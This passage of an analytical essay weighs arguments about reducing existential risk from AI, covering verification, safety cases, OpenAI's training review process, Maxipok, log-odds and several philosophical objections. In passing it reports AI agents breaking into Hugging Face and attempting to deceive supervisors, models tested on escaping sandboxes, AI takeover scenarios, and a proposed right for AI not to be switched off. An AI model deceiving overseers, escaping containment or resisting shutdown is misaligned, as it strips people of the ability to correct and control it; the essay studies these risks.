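People have proved that an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, is correct, but Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan" effort. They expect AI to do such work much faster. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of about 300 lines can check one. On one large collection of theorems, the share that AI could prove without help rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with proofs, but doubts that it will help enough, or soon enough, with models and specifications.

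Tegmark and Omohundro see neural networks as a further obstacle, because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. They propose letting a network learn a task, then having other AI tools extract what it learned as ordinary code. Tegmark reports a toy case in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a network, and researchers proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Tasks such as trading grain or advising a minister lack the exact definition and short algorithm that addition has.

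Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI might need human-level intelligence before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people think computer science has already shown that guarantees are impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument goes like this:

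1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if P stops.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any such P stops, which Turing's result rules out, so no such checker can exist.

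The argument is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. As Omohundro replied to Dickson's readers, a developer needs a proof about only one system and can design that system to make the proof possible. For example, programmers can use a language in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so every program written in it stops.

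A checker may also answer "not proven", and a regulator can then refuse to let the program run. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but it can be designed never to approve a harmful one. The size of this drawback depends on how many useful AI systems the checker rejects, and undecidability does not determine that number.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports work in progress showing that even simplified forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This limit concerns the hardest cases. Engineers routinely check chip designs with programs that solve logic problems of the same class, because the cases they meet in practice are often manageable.

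### How engineers manage without certainty

Airliners fly without proof that they will not crash. American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could cause such an accident, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

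Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers test its parts and combine the results. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for two copies of the same program, because they will make the same mistake at the same moment. Regulators therefore judge software by how rigorously its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, not by a failure probability. A neural network is hard to assess this way because nobody specified it line by line.

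British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a valve would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years it would save 0.9 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.8 million. The employer must fit a valve that costs £400,000, and probably one that costs £3 million, but need not fit one that costs £100 million.

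Industrial developers often have to bring their evidence together in a safety case, which can include proofs, test results and past failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case can't establish how much risk is acceptable.

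A safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. A public review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe. They tried to confirm this assumption when they should have been looking for faults.

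### When one failure may be final

All these methods improved through failure. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed its software. Such corrections would be impossible after an AI system caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to make them.

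The targets also allow for some disasters. If the world's airliners fly 80 million hours a year, a rate of one accident per ten million hours permits eight accidents a year. The industry can survive that, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction, so a developer would need a much stricter target for extinction than for a crash. The developer would also have far less evidence of having met that target.

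The British rule carries over better, because it compares costs and benefits without needing data from past accidents. A precaution that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would, on average, save 8,000 of the people now alive. At £2 million per life, it would justify spending £16 billion, before counting future generations. But somebody has to know that the precaution works. A developer could also take every practicable precaution and still be left with an intolerable risk, which is why British regulators also set upper limits.

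Near misses can replace some of the missing experience. After the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. But people can learn from near misses only if dangerous failures give some warning, and some might not. So these methods suit systems people can still stop and repair. A safety case for a system they couldn't stop would have to rest almost entirely on a model that nobody had been able to check against the outcome that matters.

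### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a leading model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

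According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report by 卜, the case has to cover how training shapes the model's behavior, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it. Another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

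The dissenting report is a sensible defense against what went wrong with the Nimrod. The veto is useful only if the leaders know what is happening, and in early July they didn't fully know. The automatic pause may therefore matter more, since it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the danger.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It was training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the July break-in showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now uses several layers of protection so that another may hold if one fails, though the layers may not fail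 independently.

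## The argument for improving the odds without a guarantee

Layers of protection like OpenAI's lower a risk without removing it. Whether it makes sense to treat a risk to everyone in this way depends on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe would be far worse than an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids one.
2. Some of the actions open to people change the probability of a catastrophe, and people can tell which ones lower it.
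3. No action open to them makes an OK outcome certain.
4. Other things equal, a higher probability of an acceptable outcome is better than a lower one.
5. So, other things equal, people should take the actions that lower the probability of a catastrophe, even though some risk will remain.

The conclusion would follow even without the third premise, which Tegmark and Omohundro might say is true only until someone finds the right proofs. That premise only explains why people can't do better by waiting for certainty. Suppose 500 people live below a dam and can't leave, and the dam has a 10% chance of bursting this winter and killing them all. Engineers can reduce the chance to 4% but no further. Refusing the repair because it doesn't guarantee safety would result in 30 more deaths on average.

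The argument holds only if other things are equal. If the repair would flood a different village, the argument wouldn't settle whether to go ahead.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) turned this reasoning into a rule he called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, not as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims. He hoped it would help them set the right priorities, because reducing an abstract risk that hurts nobody today is less satisfying than many projects that do less good.

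Bostrom contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Maximin is useless when every option carries some risk of extinction, though it would appeal to someone who wants a guarantee. Bostrom gave the example of a collapse of empty space, which might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. Nobody can remove this risk, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do. A follower of maximin would then choose whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom concluded would mean everyone should start partying.

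He made a stronger claim in another article, "Astronomical Waste". According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued there that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral people who want the greatest total well-being. The four premises don't require that view, since someone who cares only about people alive today can accept them all, at least when the catastrophe is extinction.

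One problem with Maxipok is that it treats all OK outcomes as equally good. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but also lock in authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. A 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok favors the government. But if an ordinary surviving future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Maxipok is therefore a better guide to large risks than to small ones.

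People could also use the rule to justify terrible acts. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a country that refuses to join an agreement to control dangerous nanotechnology. If persuasion fails and doing nothing would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, he thinks other countries would have a responsibility to use force, though no more than necessary. The reasoning is valid if the probabilities are right, but a government that wants a war has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and the war could also cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Bostrom about survival, has argued that people who plan to save the world by unethical means tend to overlook obvious ways their plans would make things worse.

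### Measuring progress in log-odds

In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people working on AI risk should aim to raise humanity's log-odds of survival. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish breaks the proposal into three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed because AI alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy. The second is that the right thing to do is to maximize the log-odds of survival. The third is that the way to do that is to adopt a mindset Yudkowsky calls "dying with dignity".

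If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p / (1 − p). The log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. Raising p from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which multiplies them by about 2.02 and adds 1.01 bits. Raising p from 50% to 51% changes the odds from 1 to 51/49, or about 1.04, which adds only 0.06 bits.

| Change in the probability of survival | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
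|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points | 1.00 bits |
| 1% to 2% | 1 percentage point | 1.01 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1 percentage point | 0.06 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 1 percentage point | 1.01 bits |

The fourth premise implies that raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 2% is as good as raising it from 50% to 51%. Either change prevents a catastrophe in one more case out of a hundred. The first gain looks about 18 times as large when measured in log-odds.

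This could lead someone to choose the wrong project. Suppose you don't know how hard alignment is. There is a 50% chance that it is nearly hopeless, with a 0.01% chance of survival, and a 50% chance that it is easier, with a 50% chance of survival. Project X would double the chance of survival in the first case and do nothing in the second. Project Y would raise the chance from 50% to 51% in the second case and do nothing in the first. X gains half a bit on average and Y gains 0.03 bits, but Y adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, a hundred times more than the 0.005 points X adds.

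Yudkowsky's reasons for using log-odds were largely emotional. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling the chance would still leave it at roughly zero, and people find it hard to keep working for a change they can't see. Log-odds make the improvement visible. Ladish accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but finds the mindset "demotivating and depressing". His alternative comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game.

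Log-odds may also describe how effort turns into results. Suppose a year's work by a research team always adds 0.1 bits to the log-odds of survival. That work would raise a 1% chance of survival by only 0.07 percentage points, but it would raise a 50% chance by 1.7 points, about 24 times as much. Nobody has shown that safety research works this way, but if it does, people should work hardest when the chance of survival is neither very low nor very high.

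### Success without an excellent plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks humanity is in that middle range. In his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on existential risk from misaligned AI barely grows and discovers nothing very surprising. He argues that every bit of improvement helps if the outcome could go either way, and he doesn't mean his estimate as reassurance.

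Karnofsky divides the problem into two parts. Developers first have to build AI that is safe and roughly as capable as a human. He thinks this might be easy, though it might also be extremely hard. Fairly simple measures could help, such as training AI "watchdogs" to point out dangers in other systems, attacking models to expose their faults, and training models on their own internal states.

People would then have to stop anyone from releasing something more dangerous. Karnofsky describes three ways this could happen. The safe systems might help find a cheap method of alignment that also works for more capable AI. They might help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards and monitoring. Or they might become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable AI.

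He expects all of this to look like a "dumpster fire" from up close, with bad decisions, incomplete rules and reckless people even in the best laboratories. But he says the same of most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox. Flawed safety work can still reduce the risk, just as a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky considers three objections: AI might very quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, human-level ability might bring ambitious and harmful goals, and a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He gives each a probability below 50%, but the chance that at least one is right could still be much higher. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%. The remaining 22% chance that all three were wrong would be enough to support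 his modest claim, but not to justify much confidence.

Some of his grounds for hope have weakened since 2023. He noted then that leading models got most of their abilities from imitating human text and had very little reinforcement learning, which he considered relatively safe. He guessed correctly that this would change, and by 2026 OpenAI was proposing safety cases for its frontier reinforcement learning runs. He also wrote that the danger grows with an AI's ability to do better by deceiving its supervisors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried something similar. These details affect his 10% figure but not his case for continuing to try.

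### How people estimate the odds

Karnofsky's 10% is a judgment, without a calculation behind it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a more explicit method. They start from an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and the three philosophers describe four main ways for that to happen:

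- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The rapid progress of recent years counts against this, and so does the possibility that millions of AI systems no cleverer than people would be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold for thousands of years, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. An accident might persuade people to agree, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them.
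- **Alignment:** powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people. It needn't be kind, since indifference would be enough. But indifferent AI might still compete with people for resources, and if it simply flew off into space, its makers would go back to work on a version that stayed.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. Every method depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and new abilities may appear before anyone has safeguards for them.

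Cappelen and colleagues compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. A catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of four chances of failure. Each chance has to take into account that the earlier routes have already failed. They illustrate the method with several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
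|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Someone who gave each route between a 5% and a 25% chance of working would put the chance of destruction between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake.) The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's, although Cappelen and colleagues describe the 6,561-fold gap as a difference in the chance of survival.

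They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, and that anyone who denies this must be unreasonably confident about particular routes. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, you must also think that alignment or oversight would have a more than 75% chance of working if both plateaus failed.

That is demanding, but the 5% is less secure than they suggest. If all four routes have the same chance of working, the risk exceeds 5% only when that chance is below about 53%. Giving each route a 60% chance puts the risk at 2.6%, and 60% doesn't seem unreasonably confident. The conclusion depends on the reader finding the objections to each route fairly strong.

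The result also depends on how many routes one lists. If a fifth route had a 50% chance of working after the other four failed, every figure in the last column would halve. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and leave that calculation to the reader. They also think starting from survival shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. It may have that psychological effect, but the arithmetic is the same as in an argument for doom whose premises are that each route fails.

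Multiplying the four numbers is valid even if the routes aren't independent, provided that each number is conditional on the earlier failures. This condition is easy to forget. If a race between countries has made a ban impossible, the same race will probably leave less time for oversight. A moderate optimist who took this into account might lower the estimate for alignment to 40% and the one for oversight to 20%. The chance of destruction would then be 12%, almost double the original.

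Subtracting the answer from 100% also doesn't give the probability of an OK outcome. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives, even though such a world might permanently waste most of humanity's potential. They also exclude disasters unrelated to AI.

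They note that the chance of destruction given a particular safety strategy may be the more relevant figure for deciding what to do. The model can at least show how much an improvement would reduce the risk under different forecasters' estimates. Raising the chance that oversight works by 10 percentage points would lower the total risk by 7.3 points for the pessimist, 3.6 for the alignment fan and 0.01 for the strong optimist, so someone who believes the strong optimist's numbers has good reason to work on something else.

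### If the future is bad

Some people doubt that survival is worth much effort because they expect the future to contain too much suffering. Suppose a future has a trillion people, 1% of whom live in agony. If the other 99% live splendidly, Bostrom could call this an OK outcome. But that 1% is 10 billion people, more than are alive today. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for agony might prefer an empty world, and would then reject the first premise. Because this disagreement is about values, no forecast about AI would change their mind.

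Other people accept that happiness can outweigh suffering but fear that it won't. Suppose surviving futures have an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth −300. Survival is then worth 20 on average. If the bad futures are worth −500 instead, survival is worth −20 on average, and an action that only made survival more likely would do harm. So the case for survival can depend on how bad the unlikely futures are, and this is among the hardest things to estimate.

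One reply is that survivors can still change course, but they couldn't under a permanent tyranny. A better reply is that Bostrom's rule already aims for OK outcomes instead of survival alone. Such a tyranny wouldn't be an OK outcome, so even people who mainly want to prevent suffering have some reason to follow the rule, though they might give more weight to preventing the worst futures than Bostrom would.

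### If nobody knows which actions help

The second premise requires people to know which actions lower the risk. Philosophers call the worry that people lack this knowledge "cluelessness." James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to judging actions by their consequences, arguing that even small acts have enormous effects that nobody can foresee.

Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. You have no reason to think that helping a stranger across the road is more likely to produce a dictator than walking past, so you can ignore both possibilities and help. She thinks the serious cases are those where people have substantial reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

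Legal rights for AI systems might be such a case. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI may be more likely to coexist peacefully with people who treat it as a partner and give it rights, and more likely to fight people who try to dominate it. But oversight requires people to be able to disable dangerous systems, and a right not to be switched off would make that harder. Suppose reasonable estimates of how AI rights would affect humanity's chance of survival range from −3 to +3 percentage points. Rights may then make a large difference, for better or worse, even though the middle of the range is zero. The effect of safety research can also be hard to judge, because some of it may backfire.

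But some actions have much more uncertain effects than others. If estimates for another measure range from +0.1 to +2 points, people can support it without knowing which estimate is right. Repairing a known hole in a sandbox is probably like this. It might make developers overconfident, but that seems a weak reason to leave the hole open.

People can also fund research before deciding. If rights for AI are equally likely to add or subtract 3 points, granting them without more evidence gains nothing on average. A reliable study would let people grant rights only if doing so helps, for an average gain of 1.5 points. But the evidence may not arrive before people have to decide.

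Total cluelessness about long-term effects would count against every other long-term aim too, including building AI quickly for its benefits. People would have to base their decisions on the effects they can foresee, so total cluelessness is a poor reason to ignore a danger that could arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. Milder cluelessness is harder to dismiss, and Karnofsky admits that some of the steps he thinks might be right could also make the situation worse.

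### Tiny chances of enormous value

In 2013 Bostrom argued that even a conservative estimate puts the number of future human lives at 10^16 or more. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. By this reasoning, a government should prefer that reduction to a program that is certain to save a million people, even though the reduction has a 99.999999% chance of making no difference.

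Many people find this absurd, and there are more extreme cases. A stranger could promise to save 10^40 lives in return for your wallet. If you thought there was one chance in 10^20 that he was telling the truth, handing over the wallet would save 10^20 lives on average. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good to a certain good, however large the certain good is.

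The obvious remedy, ignoring very small probabilities (say, those below one in a million), can cause large losses when many people apply it. Suppose 50,000 researchers could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in five million. If they all ignored their own contribution, the risk would be one percentage point higher, an expected loss of 80 million of the people now alive.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown a deeper difficulty, using a series of trades that starts with a certain good. Each trade reduces the probability of getting the good by 1% of its current value and makes the good vastly larger. Most people would accept the first trade, and the next one like it. After 2,000 trades, the probability is about two in a billion. Yet if every trade is an improvement, and improvements add up, the result must be better than the certain good. One can accept that conclusion, refuse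 one of the trades however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements always leaves things better. Each position has defenders, but all three are hard to accept.

Most of this objection need not apply to the argument for improving the odds. The median AI researcher in Grace's latest survey gave a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, which is not tiny. If a program of research and regulation reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million living people on average, without counting anyone in the distant future. One researcher's share of that might be minute, as one voter's share of an election is. The objection is much stronger against a project that has almost no chance of working and looks worthwhile only because of the figure of 10^16.

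Yudkowsky warns against pursuing such projects as if they will work, on the grounds that everyone is doomed anyway if they can't. He says people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being real. He also thinks these schemes tend to do harm and draw resources away from work that might have helped.

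### If the danger never ends

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that existential risk is very high. He shows that high risk can make reducing that risk less valuable, because people who survive this century may not survive the next.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, and each carries the same risk r. The expected number of centuries is (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ and so on, which adds up to (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, that is 0.8/0.2, or 4 centuries.

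Now suppose people halve this century's risk to 10% but can't change the risk in any later century. If they survive, they get this century plus the 4 they could expect afterwards. The expected future is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 centuries, which is half a century more than before. Removing this century's risk completely would add one century. This limit is the same for any r, because when the risk is lower, surviving the century is worth more but there is less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly.

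Half a century of civilization is still worth a great deal. If the risk is one of extinction, cutting it from 20% to 10% would save an expected 800 million of the people alive today. So the model does not refute any of the four premises, but it does undermine the claim that existential risk must outweigh everything else because of the vast future at stake.

Even if later centuries are steadily better than this one, the result doesn't change much. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the expected value at 20% risk is 20. Halving this century's risk raises it to 22.5.

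A lasting reduction in risk helps more. Halving the risk in every century would lengthen the expected future from 4 centuries to 9. In this model, a treaty or technical method that keeps working is worth far more than a precaution that gets humanity through a single crisis.

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may fall once humanity has got through a dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". The gain then depends on how low the risk falls and how soon:

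| Length of the dangerous period, at 20% risk a century | Risk per century afterwards | Expected centuries | After halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 20% | 4 | 4.5 |
| One century | 2% | 40 | 45 |
| One century | 0.1% | 800 | 900 |
| Ten centuries | 0.1% | 111 | 125 |
| Twenty centuries | 0.1% | 15.5 | 17.4 |

If the danger lasts one century and then falls to 0.1%, halving this century's risk adds 100 centuries, 200 times as much as in Thorstad's model. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction adds about two. Anyone who thinks that reducing AI risk has enormous long-term value must therefore believe that the danger is high now and will soon become very low.

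Karnofsky's essay suggests how that might happen with AI. If aligned systems came to outnumber misaligned ones, people could use the aligned ones to enforce standards and keep dangerous systems rare, so the advantage might sustain itself.

Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, think AI will tend to become more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, and that safety methods will sometimes fall behind even if they are usually ahead. Developers who had a perfectly safe system would be tempted to build a more powerful one. To have a 95% chance of surviving 3,000 years, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about 0.17% a century. Moving to other planets might not keep the risk that low, since AI could follow. Cappelen and colleagues do, however, imagine people finding a planet where machines break down.

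Neither side has much evidence about centuries this far away. Karnofsky's route to lasting safety seems possible, but the arrangements that kept AI under control would have to last longer than any government has. If they can't, the case for reducing this century's risk has to rest mainly on the benefits to people alive today and their descendants over the next few centuries.

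## Whether better odds justify building the system

The argument for improving the odds supports making advanced AI safer if somebody is going to build it anyway. Making it safer doesn't by itself justify building it, because the remaining risk may still be too high, just as a driver who has three drinks instead of six is less likely to kill someone but still shouldn't drive.

People easily confuse the two claims, partly because safety work can affect whether anyone builds a system as well as how dangerous the system is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a powerful AI, and a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if they do, so the total risk is 5%. Researchers then cut that 10% to 6%. Their success reassures investors and governments, and the chance that somebody builds the system rises to 90%. The total risk is now 0.9 × 6%, or 5.4%, so humanity is in slightly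 more danger even though the system is much safer.

This can happen only if building was fairly uncertain to begin with. If the chance of building had already been 60% or more, the total risk would have been at least 6%, and a system with a 6% risk couldn't have raised it even if somebody was certain to build it. The effect therefore matters to people who think a ban is feasible, but those who think advanced AI is almost inevitable can mostly ignore it.

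A higher total risk might also be worth accepting. In the example, the chance of getting advanced AI without a catastrophe rises from 45% to about 85%. Whether that justifies another 0.4 percentage points of risk depends on how good the AI would be and who is entitled to choose.

According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a company's owner would launch a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone, including himself, but not one with a 25% chance, a technique that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% would lead him to launch it. The actual danger would then rise from zero to 15%.

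### A climb to Armageddon

A more radical argument holds that safety work could be harmful even if it has no effect on anyone's decision to build. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

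1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. A first failure by a more powerful AI is likely to leave the world worse off.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people add safety measures than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't add safety measures to AI.

A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and the toll doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. Safety measures that delay the first failure by seven years would raise its toll to 1.28 million.

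The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making failures rarer isn't enough, because rarer failures come later and do more harm. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, which they think is unlikely for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules or switches, which limits how reliable it can realistically be. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, but a powerful system can do great damage even by acting at random. And if people use AI to improve safety, the danger will still sometimes outpace safety, and the later that happens, the worse the results will be.

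Other people reject the second premise and propose to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug, but they doubt that these could cope with a very powerful AI, because undoing harm is often harder than preventing it and nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage, just as handles fixed to a cliff would help a climber go higher and also give her something to grab if she fell.

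The remaining replies concern more than the first failure. One is that a larger failure might teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly anyway. Another is that AI's benefits might outweigh even an eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a dangerous gamble, though they say they have no strong views about it.

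The last of these replies includes the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but obviously you should still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that AI is less simple. The loss of the village might make the town take precautions, and a record of apparent safety might attract money that brings the final disaster forward. They agree that such cases need careful weighing, but think their argument survives the replies remarkably well.

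Its first premise is much less secure than they suggest. If the chance of a failure is 1% every year forever, a failure is certain to happen eventually. But if the chance is 10% in the first year and halves each year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. The premise is therefore a prediction that the yearly risk won't fall fast enough. Thorstad's critics predict the opposite when they expect a time of perils to end.

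The village example also shows a problem with the second premise. The climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI failure that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If companies carried on, humanity would suffer the small disaster and later the large one. An early failure helps only if people respond by stopping or by becoming much more careful, and a near miss can sometimes prompt the same response. The argument is a good warning against safety measures that merely hide a fault until the system is more powerful, but it is a poor reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

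### Nielsen's doubts about alignment

The scientist Michael Nielsen objects to one kind of safety work in particular. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger from superintelligence is the power it gives people, whether or not it escapes their control. It might help somebody find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone, such as a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. His argument goes roughly like this:

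1. Superintelligence would make it much easier to discover and build extremely destructive technologies.
2. Aligned systems might refuse to help, but other people would build or modify systems that don't.
3. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, so it brings superintelligence sooner.
4. The institutions that could protect people from these technologies aren't improving as quickly.
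5. So much alignment work increases the danger, even if it succeeds on its own terms.

For the second premise, he cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an open model to make it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. For the third, he cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want. Paul Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT much more polite, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race for superintelligence.

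Nielsen thinks alignment is probably necessary but not sufficient, like arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Since companies already pay for alignment, he advises people to work on things the market neglects, such as governance, defensive technology and slowing AI down. He admits he can't see a complete path to success that way either.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the case of a single superintelligence that comes to dominate the world, where alignment would matter more than anything else because nobody could correct the system afterwards. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that the market supplies it well. He thinks alignment work has probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that only one will dominate. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

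Aligned superintelligence might also be the best defense against recipes for ruin. It could spot a dangerous line of research early and help people develop vaccines or detectors. But defense can cost more than attack. Nielsen's example is fire, which anyone can start for free. In 2014, Americans spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it.

Nielsen also makes the stronger claim that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the market supplies alignment well. If companies would quickly replace a researcher who left, her work does little to reduce the risk or speed up AI. His advice to work on neglected problems is sound on that assumption, but his claim about alignment researchers needs evidence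 that their work made a difference.

### What economic growth is worth

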